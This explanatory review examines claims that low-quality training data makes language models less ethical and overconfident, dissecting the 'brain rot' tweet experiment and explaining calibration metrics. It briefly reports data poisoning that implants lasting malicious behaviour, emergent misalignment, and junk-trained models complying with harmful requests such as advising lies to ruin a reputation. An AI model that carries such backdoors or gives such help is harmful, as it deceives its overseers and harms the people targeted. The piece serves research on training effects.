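# Effects of low-quality training data on the calibration, confidence and ethical consistency of language models

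## What counts as low-quality training data, and what has been claimed about it

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from examples, most of them taken from the web, where quality varies widely. Low-quality training data is the part of that text that is trivial, false, toxic, machine-written and unchecked, or poor in some other way. Developers try to filter it out because models trained on well-written, informative text tend to be more robust.

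Claims that low-quality training data makes language models less ethical and more confidently wrong have spread well beyond the research community since October 2025. In the best-known study, *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained four small models on popular or sensational tweets. Under the heading of ethics, they tested whether the models help with harmful requests. They reported no measurement of whether the models' confidence matched their accuracy.

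### How a model is trained, and where poor text gets in

Training starts with pre-training, for which software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position, the model gives a probability to every token it knows. The penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce this penalty across trillions of tokens. The formula does not depend on whether the text is true, decent or worth reading. The model learns from a hoax in the same way as from a textbook, so quality control has to come from the choice of text.

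Poor text enters pre-training data in large amounts, sometimes deliberately. According to Xing and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 that tampering with 0.1% of the pre-training data was enough to implant malicious behaviour that survived later training.

Continual pre-training resumes pre-training on a model that has already finished its training, usually to bring it up to date. Xing and colleagues argue that this stage may be especially exposed to low-quality data, because new web text arrives daily in quantities too large to curate carefully. Their experiment used continual pre-training, so it bears most directly on updates to existing models. The same tweets might have much less effect if they were mixed with trillions of other tokens from the start of training.

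Next comes instruction tuning, in which the model trains on example requests with good answers until it follows instructions. The example sets can be small (the tweet experiment used 5,000 examples), and even a little excellent or bad data has a large effect. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that even tuning a model on ordinary, benign tasks can undo its safety training. Attributing a change in behaviour to junk data therefore requires control data, meaning the same amount of comparison text given to an otherwise identical model.

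The last stage is preference or reward training. The model writes answers, people or programs grade them, and training makes the higher-graded kind of answer more likely. The model writes most of the text at this stage, so the weak point is the grading. If graders prefer a smooth wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the model learns to sound smooth. Xing and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which small changes in the preference data led models back to unsafe answers on requests outside the training set.

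### Kinds of poor text

"Low-quality" covers texts that have little in common, and much of the confusion in the press starts there.

Trivial but engaging text, such as slogans, gossip and phrases like "TODAY ONLY" in capitals, is the kind of low-quality data that made the news. Xing and colleagues identified it in two ways. Engagement-based junk consists of tweets that are short and popular, whatever their subject. Content-based junk consists of tweets that another language model labelled superficial or sensationalist. A short, popular tweet can be true, polite and written by a human, so any harm it does is weak evidence about the effect of lies or insults. The criteria for content-based junk include conspiracy theories and exaggerated claims, so some of it is presumably false as well as trivial.

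False text can be long, careful and dull, unlike a viral tweet. A model trained on it primarily learns wrong facts, and may still reason step by step. A result about careless reasoning therefore does not necessarily apply to models trained on false text.

Toxic text, such as abuse and threats, poses a different problem. It can be factually accurate, and a model may need some of it in training to learn to recognise it. Its most plausible effect is on the kinds of text a model will produce. Whether it also worsens the model's answers to science questions remains an open question.

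The problem with unchecked machine-generated text is mostly statistical. Each page may look fine, but a model reproduces common patterns more reliably than rare ones, so a second model trained on its output gets fewer rare cases, and a third gets fewer still. Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this process, known as model collapse, in *Nature* in July 2024. The supply of such text has grown since. According to The AI Downside's *Model Collapse* (2026), the Pew Research Center reported in August 2026 that over a third of the web pages that have appeared since ChatGPT's release show signs of AI writing. However, collapse no longer looks certain, because newer research described in Caswell's *The internet is full of AI slop* (2026) suggests that even tiny amounts of human data may prevent it. Tweets written by people, however silly, do not have this statistical defect, and findings about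 model collapse do not apply to them.

Narrow sets of harmful or wrong answers differ from other low-quality data in scale and purpose. A developer or researcher might fine-tune a model on a few thousand samples of bad medical advice, for example. Because every example teaches similar behaviour, a small set can have an effect that the same number of bad pages scattered through a pre-training corpus might not. Such narrow training sometimes leads to broad bad behaviour, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The same result should not be expected from jokes and slogans that have no common lesson.

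### Confidence, calibration and ethical consistency

Three everyday ideas help in judging the popular claims.

Confidence is the probability that a model assigns to its answer. A football fan who gives her team an 80% chance of winning on Sunday is also stating a confidence.

Calibration is the agreement between confidence and accuracy over many answers. A fan who gives her team an 80% chance of winning before each of fifty matches is well calibrated if it wins forty and overconfident if it wins twenty-five. Language models are overconfident too, even without special training on low-quality data. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a study that asked people and four language models how well they expected to do at trivia questions, predictions of American football games and Oscar winners, and a drawing-recognition game. Both groups tended to overrate themselves. To show that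 low-quality data causes overconfidence, a study must therefore show that a model trained on it is more overconfident than it would have been if trained on other text.

A model can also become less accurate but stay just as well calibrated. A student who gets 80% of answers right and feels 80% sure of each is well calibrated. If, after a bad term, she gets 60% right and feels 60% sure of each, she makes twice as many mistakes but her calibration hasn't changed.

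Ethical consistency means giving the same moral judgment when a case changes only in ways that should not matter, and acting in line with that judgment. For example, someone who thinks people should return lost wallets should say so whether the question is "must she return it?" or "may she keep it?", and should hand in a wallet she finds. Harmful compliance means helping with a request that the model should refuse. A model could have either problem, ethical inconsistency or harmful compliance, without the other. It might, for instance, refuse every dangerous request and still give opposite verdicts on the same dilemma worded in two ways.

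### "Less ethical"

The first claim is based on a measurement, but a narrower one than the phrase suggests. Xing and colleagues used two benchmarks, grouped under "Ethical Norms", that they describe as testing whether models follow harmful instructions. Models trained on engagement-based junk complied with more of these instructions than models trained on control data. Personality was measured separately, with a multiple-choice questionnaire adapted from human psychology, and models trained on engagement-based junk scored higher for traits such as psychopathy and narcissism.

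The press covered the paper within days. *WIRED* ran a story on October 22, 2025. What appears to be a copy, AI News' *AI models get brain rot too* (2025), says the models became "less ethically aligned and more psychopathic according to two measures", which is loose but defensible, since there were two measures. On the same day, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported the dark traits and the skipped reasoning in the *Fortune* article *Just like humans, AI can get ‘brain rot’ from low-quality text*, but made no claim about confidence. Quiroz-Gutierrez also reported that the models became less agreeable. That is true for engagement-based junk, but content-based junk tended to increase agreeableness.

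By the end of the month, YPulse's *Brain rot content is giving AI poorer information judgment, just like humans* (2025) had conflated the two measures. It reported that the models became "more psychopathic" on "ethical benchmarks", although none of the study's ethical benchmarks measured psychopathy.

Universities used broad wording too. The Center for Autonomy, a research centre with co-authors on the paper, reported "measurable declines in ethical behavior" in its notice *UT Austin Researchers Identify “Brain Rot” Effect in Large Language Models* (2025). A year later, after the 2026 Conference on Language Modeling had accepted the paper, Texas A&M University's press release *AI models can get brain rot, too* (2026) used the milder phrase "some ethical changes" and gave an example. When asked how best to tarnish somebody's reputation, one model declined to advise before it was trained on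 junk. After training only on junk, it recommended spreading lies and gossip by word of mouth or in online reviews. The example shows that the model became more willing to help with something nasty, but not whether it would now judge slander to be acceptable or would judge it differently from one occasion to the next.

The claim looks more official because it appears in the AI incident monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. The monitor's entry, *Study Finds Low-Quality Social Media Data Causes Lasting Cognitive Decline*, lists lasting declines in "reasoning, memory, and ethical behavior" and classes the matter as a hazard, meaning a plausible future harm. An AI system wrote that summary, and a notice on the page warns readers not to report it as the OECD's official views. The warning is justified, because the page's labels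 for three news articles about the same paper contradict one another. The page classes Gizmodo's article as an actual incident, on the grounds that it shows negative effects in deployed models. The note on GreekReporter's article is correct that the harm appeared in controlled experiments and that nobody had reported it in deployed systems. Ars Technica's article is classed as neither an incident nor a hazard.

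Other details grew in the retelling:

- Several headlines in the OECD list call the damage irreversible or say there is no cure. Xing and colleagues found partial recovery after further training, though not a full return to the starting level.
- Briefly's *Does your chatbot have 'brain rot'?*, quoting the technology site ZDNET, extends the finding to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. The experiment used none of them. Its models were versions of Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen with at most eight billion parameters, small even by the standards of 2025.
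- Dataconomy's *Researchers warn that LLMs can get brain rot too* (2025) turns the result into a safety problem for "all future AI development". The paper's current version limits its findings to Twitter data and the models it studied.
- Texas A&M University dates the tweets to 2010. The paper dates them to 2021–2023.

The Good Men Project republished the release, including its date error, on November 27, 2026, as *AI Can Get ‘Brain Rot’ Like Humans Do* (2026).

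### "More confidently wrong"

The tweet study did not test the second claim, because none of its benchmarks compares how sure a model was with how often it was right. They measure accuracy on school science questions, retrieval from long texts, compliance with harmful requests, and answers to a personality questionnaire.

It is unclear who first applied the phrase "confidently wrong" to this research, but one likely source is the observation that the models made more mistakes. In early November 2025, Arabic-language headlines, which the OECD entry also lists, said that useless data makes AI "dumber" and more prone to errors. That much is fair, but a rise in errors shows a drop in accuracy and does not establish what happened to the models' confidence.

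A second element is general worry about chatbots. In May 2026, Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* criticized AI tools in general for giving wrong answers in "polished, hyper-confident language". The criticism was about how their prose sounds. A reader who had seen both stories could easily conflate them.

The one article that mentions confidence in connection with the study suggests the opposite. The Decoder's *Junk data from X makes large language models lose reasoning skills* opens with a claim of "sharp drops in reasoning and confidence", but the rest of the article gives figures for reasoning and none for confidence. If confidence had dropped along with accuracy, the models might have been no more overconfident than before.

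The idea that junk training data makes models overconfident probably comes from a finding that nearly every report repeats, though this is a guess. Xing and colleagues call the finding thought-skipping: the model answers without reasoning, without a plan, or with planned steps left out. To a human reader, a bare wrong answer can look as if it came from someone who saw no need to check. But a model can give the same bare answer whether it assigns that answer a probability of 95% or 40%, and the missing steps don't reveal which. The claim may still be true. Testing it would require comparing the probabilities that models trained on junk and on control data assign to their answers with how often those answers are right.

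## The experiment that trained models on junk tweets

The claims about junk data rest mostly on the tweet experiment by Xing and colleagues. Since October 2025, they have added comparisons with ordinary web text and randomly chosen tweets, which make the result more credible but less dramatic.

### How the team built the comparison

The team started with about a million public posts from Twitter, now X. For engagement-based junk, they picked tweets of fewer than 30 tokens with more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes. The control tweets had more than 100 tokens and no interactions. These were scarce and totaled only 1.22 million tokens, about as much text as ten novels, so the team cut the junk down to the same amount.

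Although the junk and control sets contain equal numbers of tokens, the junk set must contain more than 40,000 tweets, because each is under 30 tokens long, while the control set can contain about 12,000 at most. Texts therefore end at least three times as often in the junk training data. This may matter because Xing and colleagues suggest that short, choppy samples train a model to reply briefly.

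For content-based junk, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, labelled tweets as junk or high-quality, and the team again took 1.22 million tokens of each. Three annotators checked a sample of 141 tweets, and their labels matched the model's on 76% of them. The model's labels are usable but noisy, since the annotators considered about three in ten of the tweets it had labelled junk to be high-quality. Mislabelled tweets make the junk and control sets more alike, so the experiment may understate the effect of superficial or sensationalist text.

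Popularity was almost unrelated to length or to GPT's quality label. Both correlations were below 0.08, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Length and the quality label had a correlation of 0.46. Engagement-based junk therefore includes some poor writing because it is short, but its popularity criterion adds a factor that the quality label largely misses.

The four models were Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2.5 0.5B and Qwen3 4B, where the last figure in each name is the number of parameters in billions. The team continued pre-training each model on the tweets for three epochs (passes over the set), updating every parameter. They then instruction-tuned it on 5,000 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions with machine-written answers. They repeated the procedure with junk and control tweets mixed in different proportions. The baseline models got the Alpaca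 examples but no tweets.

The experiment includes the Alpaca step because training a chat model on a million tokens of raw tweets makes it worse at following instructions, and a model that doesn't answer the question fails any test. Without this step, Llama scored 29.6 on the long-text benchmark after training on junk tweets and 80.7 after training on control tweets. With it, the scores were 71.8 and 90.9, so instruction tuning closed more than half of the gap. On hard science questions, the gap grew slightly, from 5.2 to 7.1 points. Poor instruction-following therefore does not explain the whole difference.

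### What happened to reasoning and long-text scores

The reasoning benchmark, ARC, consists of multiple-choice science questions written for schoolchildren. Its harder part, ARC-Challenge, has 1,172 test questions, and the team ran it with and without the instruction "let's think step by step". In the long-text benchmark, RULER, the model has to find, count or combine facts hidden in about 4,000 tokens of filler.

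With step-by-step prompting, the baseline Llama answered 77.2% of the ARC-Challenge questions correctly. It scored 72.1% after training on the control tweets, which were long and unpopular, and 57.2% after training on engagement-based junk. Accuracy therefore fell by 20 points with junk and 5 with control tweets, a gap of 15 points. Random variation in which questions were selected would typically shift such a gap by about 2 points, so it can't explain the difference.

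On RULER, the baseline scored 93.9, the control model 89.7 and the junk model 71.0. The junk model could still find a single planted fact almost every time, but on the hardest of the searches with several competing keys it scored 35.6, against 96.2 for the control model. It scored 52.3 at picking out the most common words in a text, against the control model's 83.7. It could evidently still read the whole text, but had trouble when a task required it to keep several things apart.

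The mixtures give a better idea of what might happen outside the laboratory, where few developers would update a model on nothing but viral tweets. These are Llama's scores, with step-by-step prompting on ARC-Challenge:

| Share of junk in the tweets | Engagement-based: ARC-Challenge | Engagement-based: RULER | Content-based: ARC-Challenge | Content-based: RULER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (control) | 72.1 | 89.7 | 76.6 | 93.8 |
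| 20% | 71.2 | 89.7 | 77.6 | 93.4 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 80.0 | 77.3 | 93.0 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 79.0 | 77.6 | 92.9 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 71.0 | 67.7 | 86.2 |

Scores fell at almost every step as the share of engagement-based junk rose, as one would expect if the junk caused the damage. Content-based junk, such as clickbait, seems to harm this model's reasoning only when the training data contains nothing else. Training on pure junk lowered the ARC-Challenge score by 9 points, but the loss disappeared when 20% of the tweets were controls.

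Even engagement-based junk did little harm in small amounts. At a 20% share, Llama lost about one point on ARC-Challenge and nothing on RULER. Xing and colleagues calculate that social and user-generated text makes up about 17% of The Pile, a public training collection, and plenty of that text is not junk. They sensibly present their percentages as experimental doses, not as estimates of what developers use. But a headline based on the 100% junk result describes training that hardly anyone would do on purpose.

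Llama was also the most sensitive of the four models. Qwen3 4B, the least sensitive, scored 90.3 on ARC-Challenge with step-by-step prompting after training on control tweets and 86.4 after training on engagement-based junk. Its RULER scores were 94.1 and 93.3. Qwen2.5 0.5B lost about 7 points on ARC-Challenge and 20 on RULER. Content-based junk lowered the ARC-Challenge scores of these two models by less than a point.

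An odd result from Qwen3 is a reason to be cautious about the benchmarks. On ARC's easy primary-school science questions, answered without step-by-step prompting, it scored 75.0 after training on control tweets, 77.2 after a mixture with 80% junk, and 51.7 after pure junk. Yet the pure-junk model still answered 86.4% of the harder questions correctly when told to reason, so it is very unlikely to have lost its knowledge of the science. Something about how it produces or ranks direct answers must have changed, which makes the drop in score a poor measure of "cognitive decline".

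### Skipped reasoning

The team had GPT-4o-mini sort the failures in Llama's step-by-step answers into five types. Three of them, "No Thinking", "No Plan" and "Skipping Steps in Plan", are forms of thought-skipping. The other two are wrong logic and factual errors.

"No Thinking" was the most common problem. In the paper's main analysis, it occurred in over 70% of failures for every version of Llama examined, including the one trained on control tweets, so the problem existed without junk training. Junk made it worse, raising the share to 84% in the version trained on engagement-based junk.

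The brevity of the tweets, which could teach a model to write short answers, does not produce the full effect on its own. Xing and colleagues trained Llama on short tweets, whether or not they were popular. This model answered 65.7% of the questions correctly, against 57.3% for the model trained on tweets that were both short and popular. "No Thinking" accounted for 29.8% of the first model's failures and 74.8% of the second's.

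The percentages hide something, though, which shows up when one converts them into numbers of answers:

| Type of failure | Short tweets only | Short and popular tweets |
|---|---|---|
| No Thinking | 120 | 375 |
| No Plan | 144 | 53 |
| Skipping Steps in Plan | 2 | 6 |
| Wrong Logic | 2 | 8 |
| Factual Error | 134 | 59 |
| All failures | 402 | 501 |

The second model made 99 more mistakes overall but 255 more of the "No Thinking" type, while its factual errors fell by more than half. The classifier looks for factual errors in the model's reasoning, so it can't find any when the model gives no reasoning. This presumably explains the drop better than the model learning science from popular tweets. Many questions that the model would have got wrong anyway probably moved into the "No Thinking" category. That label describes what a wrong answer looks like, and the cause may be ignorance as much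 as haste.

The counts also cover only wrong answers. Measuring how much skipping hurts would require knowing how often the model skipped its reasoning and still got the answer right. The labels are also somewhat unstable. For the model trained on engagement-based junk, the share labeled "No Thinking" is 84% in one analysis and 74.8% in the other.

Comparing ARC-Challenge results with and without step-by-step prompting gives better evidence that reasoning suffered. With direct answers, the junk model scored 41.6 and the control model 46.2, but with step-by-step prompting the gap grew to 15 points. The control model gained far more from the prompting, as expected if the junk model often skips the reasoning or does it poorly.

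Skipping reasoning is not a measure of confidence, but the experiment came close to producing one. In the standard direct-answer version of ARC, the testing software calculates the probability that the model gives to each option and picks the highest, but reports only whether that option was correct.

### Junk, tweets or just more training

The original control tweets make a generous comparison, because the team chose them to be as unlike the junk as possible. The current version of the paper adds two others. One is C4, a large collection of cleaned-up web pages, and the other is a random sample of tweets. Both got the same number of tokens and the same training as the junk. Llama's scores were as follows:

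| Training text | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge, direct | ARC-Challenge, step by step | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 77.7 | 47.5 | 77.2 | 93.9 |
| Control tweets | 75.6 | 46.2 | 72.1 | 89.7 |
| C4 web text | 76.0 | 45.2 | 66.6 | 90.3 |
| Random tweets | 71.9 | 42.3 | 66.8 | 76.4 |
| Engagement-based junk | 70.2 | 41.6 | 57.2 | 71.0 |

The model trained on engagement-based junk does worst in every column, which supports the causal claim. In step-by-step reasoning, it scores 15 points below the model trained on control tweets, but 9 points below the one trained on C4, a set of ordinary, cleaned-up web pages. Training on C4 alone lowered the score by more than 10 points from the baseline, so about half of the junk-trained model's drop could come from continuing to train the baseline model on any web text with this recipe.

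Random tweets did no more harm to step-by-step reasoning than C4, but they were nearly as harmful as the junk tweets on RULER and on the direct questions. On direct ARC-Challenge questions, the difference between random and junk tweets was 0.7 points. Xing and colleagues rightly take this as evidence that the damage isn't an artefact of selecting extreme tweets. It also suggests that much of the damage on these tests comes from tweets in general, viral or not. Popularity seems to add harm mainly in step-by-step reasoning.

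The team also tested length and popularity separately, and the results point in a similar direction. When they selected tweets by length alone, Llama scored 10 points lower on step-by-step reasoning after training on short tweets than on long ones. When they selected by popularity alone, it scored 16.6 points lower after training on popular tweets than on tweets with no interactions. Length mattered more on RULER, with a gap of 16.9 points compared with 13.7 for popularity.

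The models were trained on the text of the tweets without their like counts, so the damage must come from the wording or subject matter of popular tweets. The paper leaves open what the cause is, though the team ruled out a narrow vocabulary. The ratio of distinct tokens to total tokens was about 0.035 for the junk tweets and 0.033 for the control tweets, so the junk was no more repetitive.

After a single pass over the tweets, the junk model already scored 72.3 on RULER and the control model 91.7. That gap of about 19 points hardly changed over the next two passes, so the junk model's lower score was apparently not caused by repeated training that made it memorise the tweets at the expense of other abilities.

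The learning rate matters much more. It controls how far each training step can move the model's parameters, and the team tried values ten times higher and ten times lower than their usual 0.00001:

| Learning rate | RULER: control | RULER: junk | ARC-Challenge, direct: control | ARC-Challenge, direct: junk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 40.3 | 11.6 | 37.0 | 25.2 |
| 0.00001 | 89.7 | 71.0 | 46.2 | 41.6 |
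| 0.000001 | 91.9 | 87.6 | 50.4 | 46.3 |

The junk model did worse than the control model at every setting, which supports the causal claim. But training on good tweets at a high learning rate damaged Llama far more than training on junk at the usual rate. At the highest rate, the junk model did no better on ARC-Challenge than random guessing among four options. At the lowest rate, it scored within about a point of the untrained baseline. It also learned less from the tweets at that rate, with its average prediction loss on them falling from 4.57 to 3.03, compared with 2.20 at the highest rate. The finding that junk tweets lower RULER by 19 points therefore applies to one training recipe.

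The team also tested a bigger model, Llama 3 70B. After training on engagement-based junk, its score fell from 82.4 to 80.1 on the easy questions and from 57.8 to 52.7 on ARC-Challenge. Xing and colleagues conclude that size does not protect a model, but this run had no control arm. The smaller Llama lost 2.1 points on the easy questions after training on control tweets, nearly as much as the 2.3 points the larger model lost after junk. The larger model's 5.1-point drop on ARC-Challenge looks more serious, since control tweets lowered the smaller model's score there by only 1.3 points. But a 70B model might react differently to any further training, and without a control run nobody can say how much of the loss is due to junk.

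### An effect size from four models

The paper's abstract summarises the results for all four models with one statistic: the declines are "non-trivial (Hedges' g > 0.3)". Hedges' g expresses the difference between two groups in units of the spread within the groups:

*g* = *J* × (mean of group A − mean of group B) / *s*

Here *s* is the pooled standard deviation, roughly how far a typical score lies from its group's average. *J* corrects for small groups, which otherwise tend to make the effect look larger than it is. With four models in each group, *J* is about 0.87. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

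Dividing the average difference by the spread in scores works well for comparing the heights of two groups of people, but less well for four models of very different ability. After control tweets, Qwen2.5 0.5B scores 38.1 on step-by-step ARC-Challenge and Qwen3 4B scores 90.3. Across these two models and Llama, engagement-based junk lowers scores by 8.5 points on average, but the spread between models is about 27 points. The resulting ratio is 0.31, which the correction for groups of three lowers to 0.25. The effect is therefore classed as "small", even though one of the three models lost 15 points, because the models were so unequal to begin with.

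A different choice of models could therefore change *g* a lot even if the junk data had the same effect. For example, four similar models that each lost 8 points would produce a very large *g*.

The estimate of *g* is also very imprecise because the experiment used only four models. Both groups contain the same four, so each model can be compared with itself, which gives more precision than comparing two independent groups of four. In that case the standard error would be about 0.7, and an estimate of 0.3 would be compatible with anything from a large benefit to an enormous harm. But even with the same models in both groups, if junk had no effect and each model's score were equally likely to rise or fall, all four would move in the same direction one time in eight. The paper gives 90% confidence intervals, which the team obtained by repeatedly drawing four models from the original four, allowing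 repeats, but only 35 different groups can be drawn this way. Three of the four models also belong to the Qwen family, so they are far from a random sample of language models.

Llama's results are stronger evidence against junk tweets, because the gap is large, grows with the dose and appears after one pass. But the tables give only one score for each condition and don't show how much it would vary if the team repeated the training. The control model scored 79.3 on ARC-Easy in the separate test of the Alpaca step, while a control model trained by nominally the same procedure scored 75.6 in the main results. Different control tweets or test settings may explain this, but differences of 2 or 3 points in this study are weak evidence of an effect.

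### What changed between versions

The first version of the paper allowed control tweets to have up to 500 interactions, so a tweet with 400 likes counted as unpopular. Xing and colleagues also submitted that version anonymously to the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations. The current version requires control tweets to have zero interactions, which makes the contrast with junk tweets clearer.

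The main gap shrank even though the contrast was cleaner. The control model's score on step-by-step ARC-Challenge fell from 74.9 in the first version to 72.1, while the junk model's stayed at 57.2. The gap is therefore about 15 points, down from the almost 18 that The Decoder and others reported in 2025. The control model's score for picking out common words also fell, from 84.4 to 83.7.

The first version also dated the tweets to 2010, which is probably the source of the wrong year in Texas A&M University's press release. Its table of benchmarks described ARC as visual puzzles on grids. Those puzzles belong to a different test with the same initials, and the paper's text described ARC correctly.

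The wording also became more careful. The first abstract presented the results as evidence that data quality "is a causal driver of LLM capability decay". A later one says that social effects of data "could be" such a driver, and only in continual pre-training. It also drops the claim that thought-skipping explains most of the growth in errors, a claim weakened by what the failure counts leave out. The title now calls the work a pilot study on Twitter/X, and the discussion cautions against assuming that other social media would have the same effect. Reddit, for example, has longer arguments and explanations.

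All of these results come from the team that proposed the hypothesis. According to The Decoder, the code, models and data are public, and training an eight-billion-parameter model on 1.22 million tokens takes little compute by current standards. An outside group could repeat the Llama runs ten times with different random seeds, using C4 and random tweets as controls, to find out how much of each gap is due to chance.

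## How calibration and confidence should be measured

To test whether junk data makes models overconfident, researchers need a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each answer and a grade of right or wrong. They must choose how to obtain the scores and which formula to use to compare them with the grades. Recent studies suggest that the first choice matters more.

### The definition

The usual definition comes from work on image and document classifiers. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a model perfectly calibrated if

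P(answer is right | confidence = *p*) = *p*, for every *p* from 0 to 1.

The vertical bar means "given that". Confidence must match accuracy at each confidence level separately, and a test with a limited number of questions can only estimate whether it does.

A calibration score is also an average over the questions in the test. *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores* (Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that has a confidence of 0.8 in every answer and is right 80% of the time. It looks perfectly calibrated overall, but it is right 65% of the time on one group of questions and 95% on the other. Someone who asks only questions from the harder group gets answers that are much less reliable than the confidence implies. An overall figure could likewise hide the damage if junk data made a model's science answers worse but not its geography answers,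 so results by subject are worth reporting too.

### Expected calibration error

Confidences such as 0.812 and 0.807 rarely repeat exactly, so researchers sort answers into bins of similar confidence, often ten bins that are each 0.1 wide. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins:

ECE = Σ (*n* / *N*) × |accuracy in the bin − mean confidence in the bin|

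Here *n* is the number of answers in a bin, *N* is the total number of answers, and Σ is the sum over all bins. An ECE of 0.10 means that confidence differs from accuracy by 10 percentage points on average. The formula ignores the sign of the difference, so an overconfident model and an underconfident one can have the same ECE.

With a single bin, ECE is the size of the gap between mean confidence and overall accuracy. This gap is easy to understand and, if its sign is kept, shows whether the model is overconfident or underconfident on average. But errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time whatever its confidence, and has 90% confidence in half its answers and 50% in the other half. Its mean confidence is 70%, so the gap is zero even though every answer's confidence is off by 20 points.

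The number of bins can affect the measured ECE. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on the multiple-choice exam MMLU and found a relative difference in ECE of up to about 13% between 10 and 20 bins. The model's stated confidences clustered on a few numbers such as 90, 95 and 100, so moving the edge of a bin could put many answers in a different bin. By contrast, *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) found that Llama 3's ECE in languages other than English stayed between 22.8% and 23.3% with anything from 10 to 25 bins. The choice of bins could therefore create or hide a difference of one or two percentage points between a model trained on junk data and a control model, but probably not a difference of 20 points.

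Small samples are a more serious problem because they push ECE upwards. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 25 answers at 80% confidence, it will often get 18 or 22 right instead of 20. These chance deviations average about 6 points, and they don't cancel across bins because ECE ignores their direction. With 2,500 answers in the bin, they would average about 0.6 points. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier a million times, with 200 answers and 15 bins, and ECE consistently showed a large error. They found that the bias is worst for perfectly calibrated models, which makes it harder to test whether a good model has become worse. Bins with equal numbers of answers reduce the bias, as does their "sweep" method, which uses the largest number of bins for which accuracy still rises from each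 bin to the next. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses the sweep method for language models.

ECE can also be low for a model whose confidence does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A weather forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain every day, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, has an ECE of zero. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) points out that high accuracy can also keep ECE low when confidence is uninformative. A model that is right 97% of the time and always 99% confident has an ECE of only 0.02. If new training data lowered its accuracy to 80%, its ECE would rise to 0.19, although it was already 99% confident in every answer before the new data.

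### The Brier score and its parts

The Brier score, which meteorologists used long before AI researchers did, needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1/*N*) Σ (*c* − *y*)²

The Brier score is the mean of (*c* − *y*)² over all answers, where *c* is the confidence and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. At 95% confidence, a right answer scores 0.0025 and a wrong one 0.9025. Random guessing among four options with a stated confidence of 25% gives 0.1875, the baseline that *ConfidenceBench* (2026) uses. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so a model gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it actually assigns to being right.

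The drawback is that accuracy and calibration both affect the score. Fortunately, one can separate them, and *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets out the algebra. Take a group of answers that all have confidence *p*, of which a share *q* are right. Their average squared error is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The term (*p* − *q*)² is the calibration error of the group. The term *q*(1 − *q*) would remain even if *p* were perfect, because the group mixes right and wrong answers. Averaging over all groups, with *A* for overall accuracy, gives

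Brier = average of (*p* − *q*)² − average of (*q* − *A*)² + *A*(1 − *A*).

The Brier score can be split into calibration error, resolution and uncertainty. Resolution is high when a model's confident answers are right much more often than its hesitant ones, and zero for a forecaster who always says 30%. Uncertainty depends only on accuracy and is largest when half the answers are right, so *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) warns against comparing uncertainty across different models or datasets. The split is exact only if all answers in a bin have the same confidence. In that paper, the score calculated from the three parts differed from the actual Brier score by 0.003 to 0.006 for stated confidences, so a change of that size means little.

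An experiment by Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, shows why resolution should be reported separately from ECE. They compared eight confidence scores for a two-billion-parameter model's answers, mostly to questions about a given passage. The model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.07, among the lowest in the study, but a resolution of only 0.012. A small classifier trained on the model's internal state had an ECE of 0.22 and a resolution of 0.064, the highest in the study. A researcher who looked only at ECE would have picked the model's stated confidence, which was nearly useless for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Rescaling can repair the classifier's calibration afterwards, but it can't give a score resolution that it lacks.

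### Log loss and AUROC

Log loss applies the penalty from pre-training to right and wrong answers:

Log loss = −(1/*N*) Σ [*y* ln *c* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *c*)]

Log loss penalizes a wrong answer by 0.7 at 50% confidence, 3.0 at 95%, 6.9 at 99.9% and infinity at 100%. This makes it sensitive to confident errors, the fault that popular accounts attribute to junk data. But this sensitivity also means that a single question with a faulty answer key can dominate the result, as Lane (2025) notes in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*. Models also often state a confidence of exactly 100%, so researchers have to cap it, for instance at 99%, and report the cap. Like the Brier score, log loss mixes accuracy with calibration.

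AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones:

AUROC = P(*c* of a random right answer > *c* of a random wrong answer) + ½ P(the two are equal)

An AUROC of 1 means that every right answer has a higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving all of them leaves it unchanged, even if calibration gets much worse. A model could therefore become much more overconfident after training on low-quality data while its AUROC stayed the same. A study needs both AUROC and ECE because they measure different things.

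### An example with 1,000 questions

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions before and after a change in its training data, and its accuracy falls from 77% to 57%. That is roughly the difference between Llama's step-by-step scores on ARC-Challenge without training on tweets and after training on engagement-based junk. Suppose also, using invented figures, that the model's mean confidence is 80% before the change and either 80% or 60% afterwards.

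The gap between mean confidence and accuracy is 3 points before the change. It grows to 23 points if confidence stays at 80%, but is 3 points again if confidence falls to 60%.

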